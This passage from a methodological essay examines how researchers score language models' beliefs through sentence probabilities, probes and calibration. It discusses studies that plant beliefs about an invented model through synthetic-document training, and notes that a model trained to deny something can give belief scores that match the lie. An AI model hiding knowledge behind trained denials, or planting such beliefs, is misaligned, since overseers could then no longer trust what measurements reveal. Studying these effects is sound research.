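where m is the message that the writer wants to express, g is whether the writer puts it into words grammatically, and the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. They assume that errors are rare, with probability ε, and that K different errors are possible at each step. A grammatical sentence s then has a probability of about

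P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

and a version s′ with one error, if no other likely message is equally close to it, has about

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first by the second cancels the probability of the message and leaves K / ε. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, whether the message is about the weather or a planet with several moons.

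Hu and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Under the theory, the log-likelihoods of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message, and this correlation should weaken as their meanings differ more. Both predictions held. The difference in log-likelihood within a pair also correlated with how much worse people judged the ungrammatical sentence to be.

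### Does the theory carry over to truth?

Hu and colleagues make no claims about truth, and their result does not transfer to it directly, because swapping "Paris" for "London" changes the message and leaves the grammar alone. Applying the same equations to a true sentence t and a false sentence f gives

P(t) / P(f) ≈ P(message of t) / P(message of f)

The factor that cancelled out for grammar is now the only one left.

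A matched pair does still remove something. The probability of a message can be split into the probability that a writer takes up the topic and the probability that the writer then says this particular thing about it:

P(m) = P(topic) × P(m | topic)

"The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London" are about the same topic, so comparing their likelihoods removes the effect of how often people write about that topic. The remaining difference reflects how often people who discuss the capital of France say "Paris" rather than "London". It is only as reliable a guide to the truth as the writers are, and they are usually right about capitals but often repeat the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

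Hu and colleagues assume that the chance of a grammatical error doesn't vary much from one message to another, which seems reasonable. But the chance of a falsehood varies enormously by topic. Almost nobody gets the capital of France wrong in print, while most of what people write on some other topics is mistaken. A model trained on what people write can therefore learn that grammatical sentences are more probable than ungrammatical ones on every topic, but it can't learn that true sentences are always more probable than false ones.

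To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues also assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording, which excludes the chewing gum problem by definition. This does little harm when testing grammar, because both sentences in a pair use nearly the same words. When testing facts, though, the true answer and the false one may have very different numbers of wordings.

### Grammar inside the model

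A model may represent a property of sentences separately from their probability, even when the two are correlated. Two studies from 2026 found that models do this with grammaticality. Both used linear probes and tested whether the probes were only detecting probable sentences.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, collected 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained probes on six base models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs by Warstadt and colleagues that contains much subtler errors. When all the sentences were pooled, the probes distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for log-likelihood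 per token. The probes were also slightly better at picking the grammatical sentence in each pair, with accuracies of 80% to 88% compared with 75% to 80%.

Log-likelihood and the probe scores were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP. Log-likelihood did better than the probes on pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as "The actor won the battle". This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things. Log-likelihood reflects both grammar and meaning, while the probe scores mostly reflect grammar.

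Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, with an even simpler probe. They averaged each model's activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and used the direction from one average to the other as the probe. To separate grammar from probability, they built some probes using grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected probability instead of grammar would then get new examples wrong. But the largest drop in accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points.

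Li and Kim also checked whether the probes were detecting something broader than grammar, such as general acceptability. Probes for one kind of grammatical error worked on other kinds in 55.9% of cases on average, but on sentences that differed in truth, plausibility or other non-grammatical properties in only 11.2%. When Li and Kim removed the small overlap with non-grammatical properties from the probes, the probes still detected grammar about as well as before.

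The signal they found is real but not strong. They counted a probe as successful if it clearly beat one built from shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. Their probes succeeded on 94.0% of the BLiMP sets in Qwen3-14B, but on only 13.4% in the smallest model. Among five of the models with the strongest signals, the successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In small models, comparing the probabilities of paired sentences still worked better than comparing their probe scores.

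A model can represent a distinction that its sentence probabilities show only faintly. Li and Kim conclude that grammatical information inside a model "does not necessarily propagate" into its output probabilities. If truth works the same way, premise 3 can fail even for a model that represents the truth clearly, and a low belief score would not show that the model lacks the knowledge. These studies don't establish that truth works this way. They also don't show that the models use the direction the probes found, which Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard requires.

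### Whose belief is it?

A base model that predicts text well will assign a high probability to "flat" after the text "Welcome to the newsletter of the Flat Earth Society. As our members know, the Earth is". That probability reflects how the newsletter is likely to continue, so it doesn't show that the model itself believes the Earth is flat. The probability would drop if an astronomy textbook replaced the newsletter, but the drop wouldn't show that the model had changed its mind.

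Every frame has an implied author like this, even when it doesn't name one. "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" reads like a quiz or a reference page, and people who write those usually know the answers. This may largely explain why such frames give sensible results. The model predicts what an informed writer would write, which requires having the information.

This suggests a reason why a model trained only to predict text might represent truth. Li and Kim report a hypothesis by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will predict the rest of a passage better. But such a model would also use its representation of truth to predict falsehoods. Once it has identified the newsletter as unreliable, it should assign higher probability to claims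 it represents as false than to claims it represents as true.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a more radical view, which they call bibliotechnism. It holds that language models, like printing presses or photocopiers, pass on information without creating any. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a new sentence from a model could inherit its meaning from the human texts the model was trained on. If that is all there is to a language model, a belief score only surveys the contents of those texts, and it makes no sense to ask what the model believes. They also raise a difficulty for this view, which is that models can apparently introduce new names for new things, and these names have no earlier human use to inherit their meaning from.

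If there is a believer, researchers have to specify what it is. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates from earlier work: the model as a set of trained weights, one instance of the model processing a particular text, or a persona the model takes on. Averaging over many frames comes closest to measuring the first, because it reduces the influence of any one context. A single frame measures something about an instance.

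For a post-trained model, the natural persona is the assistant that users talk to. A researcher can score the anchors at the point where the assistant would begin its answer, and it seems fair to call the result the assistant's belief. This has a serious drawback if the researcher suspects the model of hiding something, because the probability of "fictional" at that point is the probability that the assistant will say "fictional". If training has taught the assistant to deny that a thing exists, it has also raised the probability of the denial, so the belief score will match the lie. Moving the frame out of the conversation and into an ordinary document, where the assistant isn't the one speaking, might get round the trained denial. But the score might then only measure what the model expects from some other writer.

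### What careful design can and can't fix

Researchers who use belief scores have a good reply to many of these objections, which is that they don't compare arbitrary sentences. They keep the frame and the anchors fixed and change only the item. As a simplification, suppose that the log-odds of "real" against "fictional" for an item i are a sum of three parts:

log P(real | i) − log P(fictional | i) = w + tᵢ + aᵢ

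Here w is the preference for one word over the other in this frame, tᵢ is the effect of what the model represents as true about the item, and aᵢ is the effect of everything else about the item, such as the words that usually appear near it. Subtracting the log-odds for Narnia from the log-odds for penicillin removes w. The length of the anchors, how common they are and the style of the frame then no longer matter, as long as they affect both items equally.

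A fixed frame also keeps the implied author the same for every item, so differences between items don't come from a change of speaker. Naming the two options in the question removes much of the problem of multiple wordings, and the anchor mass measures how well this worked. Both are improvements over comparing "Ghosts are real" with "Penicillin is real".

The remaining problem is in aᵢ. Texts about Narnia often contain words like "fictional", "fantasy" and "novel", and texts about penicillin seldom do, so a model could separate the two by association alone. Invented names help because "Orrenhaus Labs" has never appeared next to "fictional" in any text, although "Labs" still suggests a company. Comparing a model before and after some training helps more, because w and aᵢ cancel if the training doesn't change them. In the experiment by Nutter and colleagues, the Tyrell Corporation's rise is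 hard to explain by new associations with its name, because the training was about other things. A general shift towards the word "real" could still produce it.

A new frame can change which people the model is predicting, but it can't remove the influence of what people usually write, because that is most of what the model has to learn from on a factual question. For example, after "A goldfish's memory lasts about three", a model may prefer "seconds". After "Is it true that goldfish forget everything within seconds?", the same model may prefer "no", because people who ask this question in writing are usually about to correct the myth. An interpretationist would want to know which preference better predicts what the model does elsewhere, such as when it helps someone train a goldfish to come to a bell. Herrmann and Levinstein would want to know which one comes from an internal representation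 of truth, and more sentence probabilities won't answer either question.

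## How much the choice of words changes the score

The goldfish frames show that rewording can reverse a model's preferred answer. Researchers have measured such effects, often large ones, since shortly after the first tests of factual knowledge.

### Lessons from fill-in-the-blank tests

Petroni and colleagues wrote a single template for each type of fact. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues pointed out that a model might have learned a fact from sentences worded differently from the template. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, so a test with one template gives only a lower bound on what the model knows.

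They found new templates by searching Wikipedia for the words that connect known pairs, such as "Barack Obama" and "Hawaii", and by translating templates into German and back. They chose the best ones on one set of facts and measured accuracy on another. For the smaller version of BERT, accuracy rose from 31.1% with the hand-written templates to 34.1% with the best single replacements and 39.6% with weighted combinations. Some tiny edits mattered, such as changing "plays in" to "plays at", which raised accuracy on the positions of sports players by 23.2 percentage points.

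The new templates raised accuracy partly by uncovering hidden knowledge and partly by steering the model towards answers that are very common in some of the collections. More than half of the native languages, for example, are French. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal weight, the best single replacements scored 22.8%, the same as the hand-written templates. The combinations still did better, at 26.6%.

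The lower-bound argument also depends on having many possible answers. A model that picks the right word out of thousands is unlikely to have done so by luck, but a belief score has only two anchors. Suppose a model has no view about Orrenhaus Labs, and its score in each frame favours "real" or "made up" at random. With five frames, there is a 97% chance that at least one will favour "real". So if a researcher tries frames until one gives the expected answer, that result doesn't show that the model believed it all along.

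Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models give the same answer, right or wrong, when the wording changes. They assembled 328 sentence templates for 38 types of fact and restricted the models to sensible answers, such as place names for a birthplace. The most consistent model, a large version of BERT, gave matching answers for only 61.1% of template pairs. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar.

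This model was more consistent on facts that at least one template got right (65.2%) than on facts that none did (48.1%), so disagreement between templates is a weak sign that the model hasn't learned a fact. Agreement isn't proof of learning either, because training can make a model more consistent and less accurate. When Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to answer consistently, without continuing its ordinary training on text, consistency rose to 80.8% while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

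In *多角的な評価から大規模言語モデルにおける事実知識の想起の要因分析*, a Japanese paper on how language models recall facts, 趙, 吉永 and 大葉 (2025) ran a much larger test on newer models. They used 4,100 templates for 41 types of fact and drew 50,000 random sets of prompts, with one prompt per fact in each set. They reported the mean, range and standard deviation of accuracy across the sets. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mean was 33.9%, and the best and worst sets were 26 points apart. Adding four solved examples that used the same template raised the mean to 66.2% and cut the range to 2.9 points.

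Even then, different prompts about the same fact gave matching answers only 42% of the time. Some of these facts have several right answers, which explains part of the disagreement. But a steady average can hide answers that change from one prompt to the next. This matters for belief scores because researchers often want to know what a model believes about one particular thing.

### Fifteen ways to ask whether something is real

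Nutter and colleagues tested fifteen frames, and their results show how much wording affects a current belief score. For nine of the frames, the table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the average scores of real and unreal things. All figures are for unmodified models.

| Frame | Anchors | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Single figure | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is X real or imaginary? It is | real / imaginary | 92.3 | 85.0 | – | Yes |
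| Does X exist in the real world? X is | real / made up | 93.0 | 62.8 | – | Yes |
| Is X real or fictional? It is | real / fictional | 89.1 | 78.0 | – | Yes |
| Is X a real thing or a made-up one? It's | real / made up | 74.0 | 80.6 | – | Yes |
| Is X real or fake? It is | real / fake | – | – | 72.3 | No |
| X is | a real / a fictional | – | – | 43.0 | No |
| Is X something that actually exists? X | exists / does not exist | – | – | 13.0 | No |
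| Is X a character or thing from fiction, or from the real world? X is from | the real world / fiction | – | – | 4.8 | No |
| In truth, X is | real / not real | – | – | 0.0 | No |

The gaps for the kept frames compare real things with made-up names. For each rejected frame, Nutter and colleagues give only one figure, usually from an earlier list of test items. Small differences between kept and rejected frames therefore mean little, but a difference between 92 and zero is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

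All seven kept frames ask a question and then begin the answer, which gives the writer a reason to say whether the thing exists. "In truth, Mount Everest is" gives no such reason, and a writer would probably go on to describe the mountain, which may be why that frame failed. Asking a question isn't enough, though. The frame about "a character or thing from fiction" also asks one, and its gap was only 4.8 points. Its anchors differ in length, and "world" is almost certain to follow "the real", so the length correction may have inflated the longer anchor's score, as it did with "made up" in the Orrenhaus example. This frame is also one of only two that mention the unreal option first, and both failed.

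The two frames with the word "fake" had gaps of 72.3 and 63.2 points, above the 50-point threshold, but the researchers rejected them based on a separate test with fictional things. Perhaps this is because Harry Potter is fictional but not a fake. "Fake", "fictional" and "made up" are all opposites of "real", but they have different meanings, so a model that distinguishes between them will answer the questions differently.

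A frame that works well on one model may work less well on another. "Does X exist in the real world?" had the largest gap of the seven kept frames on Qwen3-14B and the smallest on Llama-3.3-70B. Jiang and colleagues saw something similar with their weighted combinations. ERNIE, a model related to BERT, had an accuracy of 42.3% with weights fitted to ERNIE itself and 38.7% with weights fitted to BERT.

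### What the training changed

Nutter and colleagues used the seven frames to measure a side effect of synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained models on about 40,000 invented documents for each of four behaviours, such as putting animal welfare ahead of the user's request. The documents describe PRISM-4, an invented language model, and Nexus Research, the invented company that developed it. Ideally, a model would come to believe that both exist without changing its other beliefs about what exists.

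They compared two ways of training on the documents. In direct training, they trained the post-trained model. In grafting, they trained the base model and then added the resulting change in its weights to the post-trained model. The table shows the average belief scores across the four behaviours, in per cent.

| Model | Real things | Known fiction | Made-up names | PRISM-4 and its maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
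| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 93 | 8 | 6 | 25 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct training | 90 | 52 | 59 | 95 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafting | 93 | 30 | 23 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 95 | 8 | 17 | 39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct training | 94 | 43 | 71 | 95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafting | 95 | 14 | 29 | 98 |

Both methods raised the scores for PRISM-4 and its maker to almost 100%. Direct training also raised the scores of things that the documents never mentioned, while grafting raised them much less. The researchers also trained a base model on the documents, mixed with ordinary text, and did the post-training afterwards. Its score for made-up names was only 5 points above that of a comparison model that had not seen the documents. The side effect therefore seems to come mostly from training on the documents after post-training, rather than from the documents themselves.

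The scores of 25% and 39% for PRISM-4 and its maker before training are probably too high because of the wording around the frames. Each score is an average over three system prompts: an empty one, a generic one, and one that begins "You are PRISM-4, a state-of-the-art language model" and names Nexus Research as the developer. A third of each average thus comes from a prompt that states what is being tested. This doesn't affect the scores for Narnia or Orrenhaus Labs in the same way, so a system prompt can distort the score for only some of the items.

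### Comparing the scores with sampled answers

Most of the kept frames have a low anchor mass. The median was below 0.05 for five of the seven on Llama-3.3-70B and for four on Qwen3-14B. To check whether this distorted the results, Nutter and colleagues had the models continue the text instead, sampling eight continuations for every combination of item, frame and system prompt on 125 of the items. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each continuation treated the thing as real or fictional, or left it unclear. The two methods had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 group averages, such as the average for made-up names on Qwen3-14B after direct training.

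That is good evidence that the low anchor mass didn't create the overall pattern, but a high correlation was fairly easy to get. The group averages run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so two methods that put real things near the top and made-up names near the bottom will correlate strongly even if they disagree about individual items. A third of the averages come from the unmodified models, which each appear three times, once for every stage of training. Both methods also use the same frames. The comparison therefore tests whether the anchors represent the model's other answers to these questions, but it can't show whether the questions are good.

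The methods also disagree about how strongly the models believe things. This table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on the items in the comparison.

| Version | Type of item | Belief score | Sampled answers that treat it as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Real | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| Unmodified | Known fiction | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| Unmodified | Made-up | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Direct training | Real | 91.5% | 98.5% |
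| Direct training | Known fiction | 52.8% | 30.3% |
| Direct training | Made-up | 60.1% | 58.2% |

The length correction can explain much of the disagreement for the unmodified model. If each anchor is a single token followed by a full stop, the correction takes the square root of both probabilities, and therefore of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 in favor of "real" become about 10 to 1, which is a belief score of 91%. So a score of 91% for penicillin doesn't mean that the model assigns a 9% probability to penicillin being fictional.

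Taking the square root of the odds can't explain the gap between 52.8% and 30.3% for known fiction after direct training, because it can't move a probability from one side of 50% to the other. The most likely explanation is that most of the continuations outside the anchors, such as "a fictional character", treated the thing as fictional. A reader who took 52.8% literally would think the model was more likely than not to call Harry Potter real, but it called fictional things real less than a third of the time.

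The sampled figures also depend on how unclear answers are counted. After direct training of Llama-3.3-70B, the judge could classify only 32% of the continuations about made-up names, compared with 71% after grafting. If unclear answers are left out, direct training produced 59.7 points more belief in made-up names than grafting did. The difference is 43.9 points if they count as denials, and 24.6 points if they count as half. Direct training produced more belief under all three rules, but the largest difference is more than twice the smallest.

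### Comparing the scores with linear probes

Direct training also narrowed the gap between real things and made-up names on the linear probes that Nutter and colleagues trained on ordinary facts. On Qwen3-14B, the gap fell from 30.0 to 9.7 points, a loss of about two thirds, much like the loss on the belief score.

But the two methods show the loss in different places. On the belief score, real things stayed almost level (93% before and 90% after) while made-up names rose from 6% to 59%, which suggests that the model started to believe in things that don't exist. On the probes, real things fell from 76% to 60% while made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%, which suggests that the model became less sure of real things.

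Some of the change in the probes' scores may come from a fault in the probes. The researchers fitted them to the unmodified model, and training changes the activations that the probes take as input. A probe that no longer fits will tend to give every statement a score closer to 50%, which is roughly what happened. After direct training, the probes on Qwen3-14B still worked on ordinary facts, but less well. Their average AUC with a generic system prompt fell from 0.975 to 0.893.

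Wording affects the probes as well. Nutter and colleagues averaged the probe scores over four statements:

- "X exists in the real world"
- "X is fictional"
- "X exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend"
- "X is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction"

They reversed the scores for the second and fourth, so that a high score always counts towards existence. For Harry Potter, a perfect probe would give 0 on the first two and 1 on the last two, for an average of 50%. The unmodified Qwen3-14B's average of 51.5% on fictional things is therefore no sign that it half believed in them.

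A smaller gap needn't mean that a model has stopped distinguishing real things from unreal ones. After direct training, Llama-3.3-70B's gap between real things and made-up names on the probes fell from 28.6 to 11.1 points. But the probes still ranked real things above all the unreal ones almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.82, down from 0.84.

The belief scores for this model seem to follow the same pattern. In the comparison with sampled answers, real things averaged 92.8% and made-up names 71.3%. Each average covers 40 items and has a margin of error of about one point. Margins that small imply that scores within each group were close together, so nearly every real thing must still have scored above nearly every made-up name. A threshold of 82% would therefore separate the groups almost perfectly, although a threshold of 50% would classify both as real. The model's answers had still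 changed a great deal, with 65% of the continuations that the judge could classify treating made-up names as real.

### Choosing frames by known answers

Rejecting frames that give Mount Everest and an invented mountain similar scores is a sensible check, because it makes a later result of "no change" worth reporting. If the researchers had used "In truth, X is" to look for damage from training, they would have found none, because that frame showed no gap between real and invented mountains to begin with.

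If a frame makes a model look unsure whether penicillin exists, a researcher can reasonably blame the frame and drop it. But a researcher who always does this can never discover that a model is wrong or unsure about something. This risk grows with the number of frames tried. Jiang and colleagues had a program rewrite templates word by word to make the right answers more probable. The share of facts that at least one template got right went up, but the accuracy of the weighted combinations on new facts dropped slightly, from 38.1% to 37.5%. They suspected that some templates had become too closely fitted to the facts used to improve them.

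Many of the beliefs that matter most have no list of known answers to test a frame against. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that its developers read its conversations. Frames that separate penicillin from Narnia show that the model can use the words "real" and "fictional" sensibly, but not that a frame about monitoring measures a belief about monitoring. The researcher could test the monitoring frame on similar claims with known answers, such as whether banks record telephone calls, but the model may have been trained to talk about itself in ways that don't apply to banks.

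Training can also invalidate a frame that worked before. All seven kept frames mention "real" before any opposite. If direct training taught a model to choose the first option, real things would keep their high scores and the scores of made-up names would rise, which is the pattern Nutter and colleagues found. The sampled answers wouldn't reveal this, because they came from the same frames.

The probes help somewhat here because their statements don't offer a choice between two options. On Qwen3-14B, their AUC for separating real from unreal things fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training, so the habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC barely fell, so a change in how the model answers this kind of question remains a serious possibility. Running the frames again with the options reversed would be an easy way to check.

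### A procedure for testing the wording

The following steps would catch most of these problems at little extra cost.

1. Write a dozen or more frames before scoring any of them, and record the list. Use several opposites of the main word and several sentence forms. The seven kept frames in the study above use only four opposites, and some are near copies of each other, so they provide fewer than seven independent measurements.
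2. If some frames have to go, choose which to drop using half of the control items, and report results on the other half. Publish the scores of the rejected frames on the same items.
3. Run every frame with the options in both orders. Check that no system prompt states or implies the claim under test.
4. Include control items with known answers that resemble the item in question. For an unknown company, these would be obscure real companies and invented ones. Score them again after any training, and look at how well the frames rank them as well as at the gap between the averages.
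5. For any frame with a low anchor mass, read a sample of the model's continuations.
6. Report the score from every frame, along with the mean, the range and the standard deviation.

Here is how the third step works, with invented numbers. After "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or imaginary? It is", a model gives "real" 70% of the anchor probability. After "Is Orrenhaus Labs imaginary or real? It is", it gives "real" 40%. Suppose the log-odds of "real" are the sum of a preference for the answer, b, and a preference for whichever option comes first, o:

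b + o = log(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

b − o = log(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

Adding the two equations gives b = 0.22, which corresponds to a score of about 55%. Subtracting them gives o = 0.63, so the order of the options matters almost three times as much as the model's preference between them. A researcher who used only the first order would have reported 70%.

The last step matters because the usual margins of error don't account for the choice of frames. Nutter and colleagues calculate theirs from the variation between items, which indicates only how much the result might change with other real and made-up things. Their average gap on the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B was 78.0 points, but the gaps for the seven frames ranged from 62.8 to 85.0, even after the screening had removed the worst frames.

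## What it takes for a score to be calibrated

Suppose a researcher has tried every sensible wording, and the belief score for "Orrenhaus Labs is real" keeps coming out at about 70%. The number still needs an interpretation. Researchers use the word "calibrated" for three different properties, and a score can have one of them without the other two:

- The cut-off between yes and no is in the right place.
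- Answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time.
- A score of 70% means that the model itself is 70% sure.

### Where yes turns into no

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model whether each of six statements is true and records the margin, which is the log-probability of YES minus that of NO. The three true statements have margins of 5, 6 and 7, and the three false ones have margins of 2, 3 and 4. The model gives the more probable answer, which is YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it answers YES to all six and gets 50% right, no better than guessing. Yet every true statement has a higher margin than every false one, so the ranking is perfect, with an AUC of 1. A cut-off at 4.5 instead of 0 would give 100% accuracy without any change to the model.

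The threshold offset is the distance between the average margin and the point where the answer changes. Here the average margin is 4.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the offset is about 2.6 standard deviations. Real offsets can be larger. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) measured an offset of 4.6 standard deviations in a small model that answered YES to everything, and corrected much of the resulting error by fitting a single number.

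This kind of problem is hard to see in a belief score. The margin is the log-odds of the belief score for YES, so margins of 2 to 7 become scores of 88% to 99.9%, and the right cut-off is 98.9%. A researcher who used a cut-off of 50% would conclude that the model believed all six statements.

Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, had a similar problem in *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026). On 200 arithmetic questions with several candidate answers each, its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.985. But at the usual 50% cut-off, it accepted exactly the right candidates on only 88 questions, and on 55 it accepted more than one. Part of the shortfall comes from requiring the model to judge every candidate correctly, but the misplaced cut-off probably explains much of it.

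### Contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to find the cut-off without extra labelled data. It found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt, answers near the end of it, and words that are common in ordinary text. In one case, swapping two solved examples cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. These biases mostly pushed all the scores in the same direction. For one prompt about film reviews, moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy.

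Their method, contextual calibration, works like this:

1. Write the prompt, including any solved examples. One of theirs labels "Subpar acting" as negative and "Beautiful film" as positive.
2. Put "N/A" where the next review would go. An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.
3. Replace "N/A" with a real review, and divide each label's probability by the probability it had for "N/A".
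4. Choose the label with the larger result.

Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the verdict changes to negative. With two labels, this only moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. The PMI correction uses the same arithmetic. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a hidden word.

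Zhao and colleagues' method produced large gains when the prompt contained no solved examples. It raised the biggest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% at sorting news stories by topic, and from 23.5% to 30.1% on the LAMA test of facts. With four solved examples, accuracy on LAMA fell slightly, from 62.0% to 61.8%. The researchers compared their method to zeroing a weighing scale, and stressed that its goal is different from making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

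Later work found that "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If the sentence and the question are both "N/A", the model may say yes because they are identical. Batch calibration avoids made-up inputs by using the average score of the test items as the reference point. But this only works if the items are a fair mixture of claims the model believes and claims it rejects. If a researcher tests ten claims and the model believes all of them, centring the scores on their average will make it look as if the model rejects some.

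*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that several of these methods answer "positive" when the log-odds exceed a reference point, but choose that point differently. None of them can help if the scores don't rank the items. In nine of the conditions tested, the centred log-odds carried no information about the item, and no method helped in eight of those.

The right cut-off can also change with the answer words. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added unrelated text to questions about pictures. On one set of questions, this lowered the margins when the answers were "Yes" and "No" but raised them when the answers were "True" and "False". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contextual calibration and several of its successors focus on single-token labels. An anchor with more than one token, such as "made up", therefore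 needs more care.

Applied to belief scores, contextual calibration would have the researcher ask "Is N/A real or fictional?" and treat the result as the point of complete uncertainty. There is no obvious reason why a model should be completely uncertain about that question. Known cases such as penicillin and Narnia are a better guide.

### Being right as often as the score suggests

The percentages can still be wrong when the cut-off is in the right place. After subtracting 4.5 from each of the six margins, the true statements score 62%, 82% and 92% for YES, and the false ones score the same for NO. The model's average confidence is 79%, but all its answers are correct, so it is underconfident by 21 percentage points.

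To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. A model can get a perfect result without knowing anything. On questions with four options, it can give every option a score of 25%, since a quarter of the options are right. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score too, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 25% gets 0.1875.

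Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether three early models had calibrated probabilities when answering questions, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results from Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with size and with solved examples. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

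They then introduced P(True), a score obtained by asking a model to judge a proposed answer. On a mixture of right and wrong answers from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. P(True) was then poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without solved examples, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. The examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the score ranked right answers above wrong ones, so the score already contained much of the information without them.

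Kadavath and colleagues also tried a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The temperature divides the log-odds. At 2.5, odds of 99 to 1 become about 6 to 1, so a score of 99% becomes 86%. Like taking the square root of the odds, this can't move a score across 50%, so it can't correct a misplaced cut-off.

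*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the P(True) test on newer models, asking about all four options of each question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 | 11.3 |
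| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.1 | 65.5 |

Post-training made calibration worse in all six models. The smallest Gemma shows why the Brier score matters. Its base model had the lowest calibration error in the table, but its Brier score was 0.188, about what it would get by always saying 25%. The post-trained models also gave an answer a higher P(True), by 16 points on average, when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it.

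*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the damage to the tests that developers train towards. Most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess is always the better choice. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), post-training worsened calibration in five of eight pairs of models but improved it in three. One of the improved models was Llama 3.1 8B, whose calibration got worse in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and measured confidence differently, so it makes little sense to call a model calibrated without naming the task.

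*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and found that base models were well calibrated. The share of samples with the most common meaning closely matched how often that meaning was right. This result doesn't carry over to a score based on two anchors, because that score leaves out most of the model's other wordings. Nutter and colleagues found that scored and sampled answers can differ a lot in practice.

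### Self-Aware Knowledge Probing

The most direct test of calibration for scored sentences is *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, January 2026), which used 7,731 facts of 60 types, each with a fixed list of possible answers. For the place where Balach Marri died, for example, a model scores "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran" and so on. Its answer is the one in the sentence with the highest log-likelihood. Most types have about six or seven options, but 14 types, in which no two subjects share an answer, have 60.

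The researchers convert the likelihoods into shares that add up to 1, so each share is a belief score with more than two anchors. They then measure confidence in three ways.

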